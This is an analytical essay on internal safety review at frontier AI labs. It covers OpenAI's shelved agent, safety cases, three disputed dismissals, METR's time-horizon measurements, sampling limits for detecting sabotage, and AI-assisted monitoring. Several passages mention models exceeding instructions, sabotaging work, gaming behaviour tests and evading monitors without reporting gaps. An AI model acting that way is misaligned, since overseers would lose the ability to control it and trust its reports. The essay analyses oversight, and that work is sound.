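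GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that internal review changed a decision, because OpenAI planned to release it and then did not. OpenAI had other reasons to hold it back, since customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and its executives were due at the White House the next day. Still, shelving a finished product is expensive if the aim is only to look responsible. The September pause is weaker evidence of foresight because OpenAI, like NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, stopped work after something had gone wrong.

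In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. The exact number is uncertain because it comes from a forecasting model, but a small effect makes sense because Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its rivals' work continue during the delay. Similarly, NASA's 20-month pause in crewed flights delayed the Moon landing by less than 20 months because engineers kept working on the rest of Apollo.

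The delay does little to slow AI down, but it looks much more useful as time to prepare. If Anthropic's safety staff get six extra weeks to fix problems before a large training run, and the company falls only a few days behind, it loses very little. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what they manage to fix, which nobody outside the company can yet judge.

### Safety cases and the final decision

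On September 28 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI admitted it could not yet match that rigor, because models show unexpected behavior at each new level of ability. By November it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release.

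The review before staff use matters most because government testing usually misses that stage. The documents resemble the hazard reports that the first reactor designers wrote for their safety committee and, like those reports, they cannot cover an accident that nobody has imagined.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders decide whether to approve them. A board committee oversees those decisions. This works well when the leaders agree with the reviewers, as they apparently did about GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that the reviewers opposed and the leaders badly wanted to release would be a harder test.

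One of OpenAI's rules strengthens reviewers' position by putting the burden of proof on people who want to keep going. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, the process that triggered it stops immediately. A rule like this would have helped the engineers who worried about the cold before Challenger's launch. The rule's value depends on whether managers let it interrupt an expensive training run.

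### Three dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

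The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to Korbak, OpenAI objected to the way Korbak communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle the dispute without the investigation's evidence. OpenAI needs to control sensitive information, and it would share less with outside evaluators if staff ignored the rules for sharing it. But if Korbak's account is right, the company punished someone for helping the kind of outside review it had just promised. Either way, OpenAI can dismiss its internal reviewers, who may have to oppose its plans. Thomas Baron, the inspector who complained about the Apollo spacecraft, was in the same position at North American.

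The dismissals could also hinder the embedded assessors, who depend on employees to tell them where to look. OpenAI's rules for the assessors, published five weeks later, cover discussions with employees. Clear rules could reassure employees about what they are allowed to share. An independent hearing before the company dismisses a safety researcher would help more, because it would protect honest critics and make it easier to believe that a justified dismissal was justified.

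### Tests that age while people build them

Reviewers with good access and secure jobs would still need a way to measure the hazard. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

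Suppose a team spends three months building a test for models with a 27-hour horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.8 in that time, so models can do 48-hour tasks when the test is ready. The horizon reaches about 86 hours if the test takes six months, and about 270 hours if it takes a year. At METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every seven months, for 2019 to 2024, the horizon would have grown by a factor of only 1.3 in three months.

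The team could plan ahead and write 48-hour tasks from the start. This solves the timing problem but takes more work, because skilled people have to be timed on each task. Three attempts at each of 50 such tasks would take 7,200 hours, or about 14 people working full-time for three months. Doubling the task length would double the work. METR could use fewer tasks or attempts, but its estimates would be less certain.

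A time horizon also provides little evidence about what a model is likely to do with its abilities. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behavior, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety, and wants companies to publish their evidence so that outside researchers can develop standards.

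This is a good argument for openness, but the evaluators can already check simpler claims, such as whether a company's monitors cover every internal use of a model, or whether its public statements match its private ones. In 1955, the Laboratory of Biologics Control had no reliable test for tiny amounts of live polio virus, but it could have asked Cutter how many lots the company had thrown away.

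Rare behavior is difficult to measure even with good tests. If evaluators read 3,000 records of a model's work and find no sabotage, they can be 95 percent confident that it occurs in fewer than about one record in 1,000. If the company's agents carry out a million tasks, there could still be nearly 1,000 cases of sabotage. This estimate also depends on evaluators recognizing sabotage when they read it, and models are becoming harder to monitor.

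### AI as a reviewer

Nobody can read a million records, so reviewers increasingly use AI. OpenAI uses automated investigators to follow up on suspicious behavior. At Anthropic, METR used most of its free access to models for data analysis. Automated review can grow with the amount of work under review, as long as the company pays for it. OpenAI expected its new monitoring to need about 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

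Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has studied how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, using a model that some of his colleagues dispute. A discussion of his work describes a limit that also applies to review. If half the job cannot go faster, speeding up the other half can at most double the overall pace. More generally, if AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

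| Share of a review that AI can do | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Limit if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |

If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, its reviewers have to work twice as fast to keep up. To do that with AI that is ten times as fast as a person, they would have to hand over about 56 percent of their work to it. This seems possible for reading records and writing test code. It is harder to see how AI could speed up interviews with staff, negotiations over access and redactions, or a decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At the general rate METR reports, time horizons would have grown by about 60 percent during its 11 weeks at Anthropic.

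An automated reviewer has to be trustworthy as well as fast. If a company uses its own model to check a similar one, both may miss the same faults, and a model that has learned to evade monitoring might not report the gaps it finds. Evaluators can reduce these risks by using another developer's model. They can also plant known faults and count how many the automated reviewer catches, though this doesn't show whether it would catch faults they didn't think to plant. METR recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, and the two have provisionally agreed to do so again.
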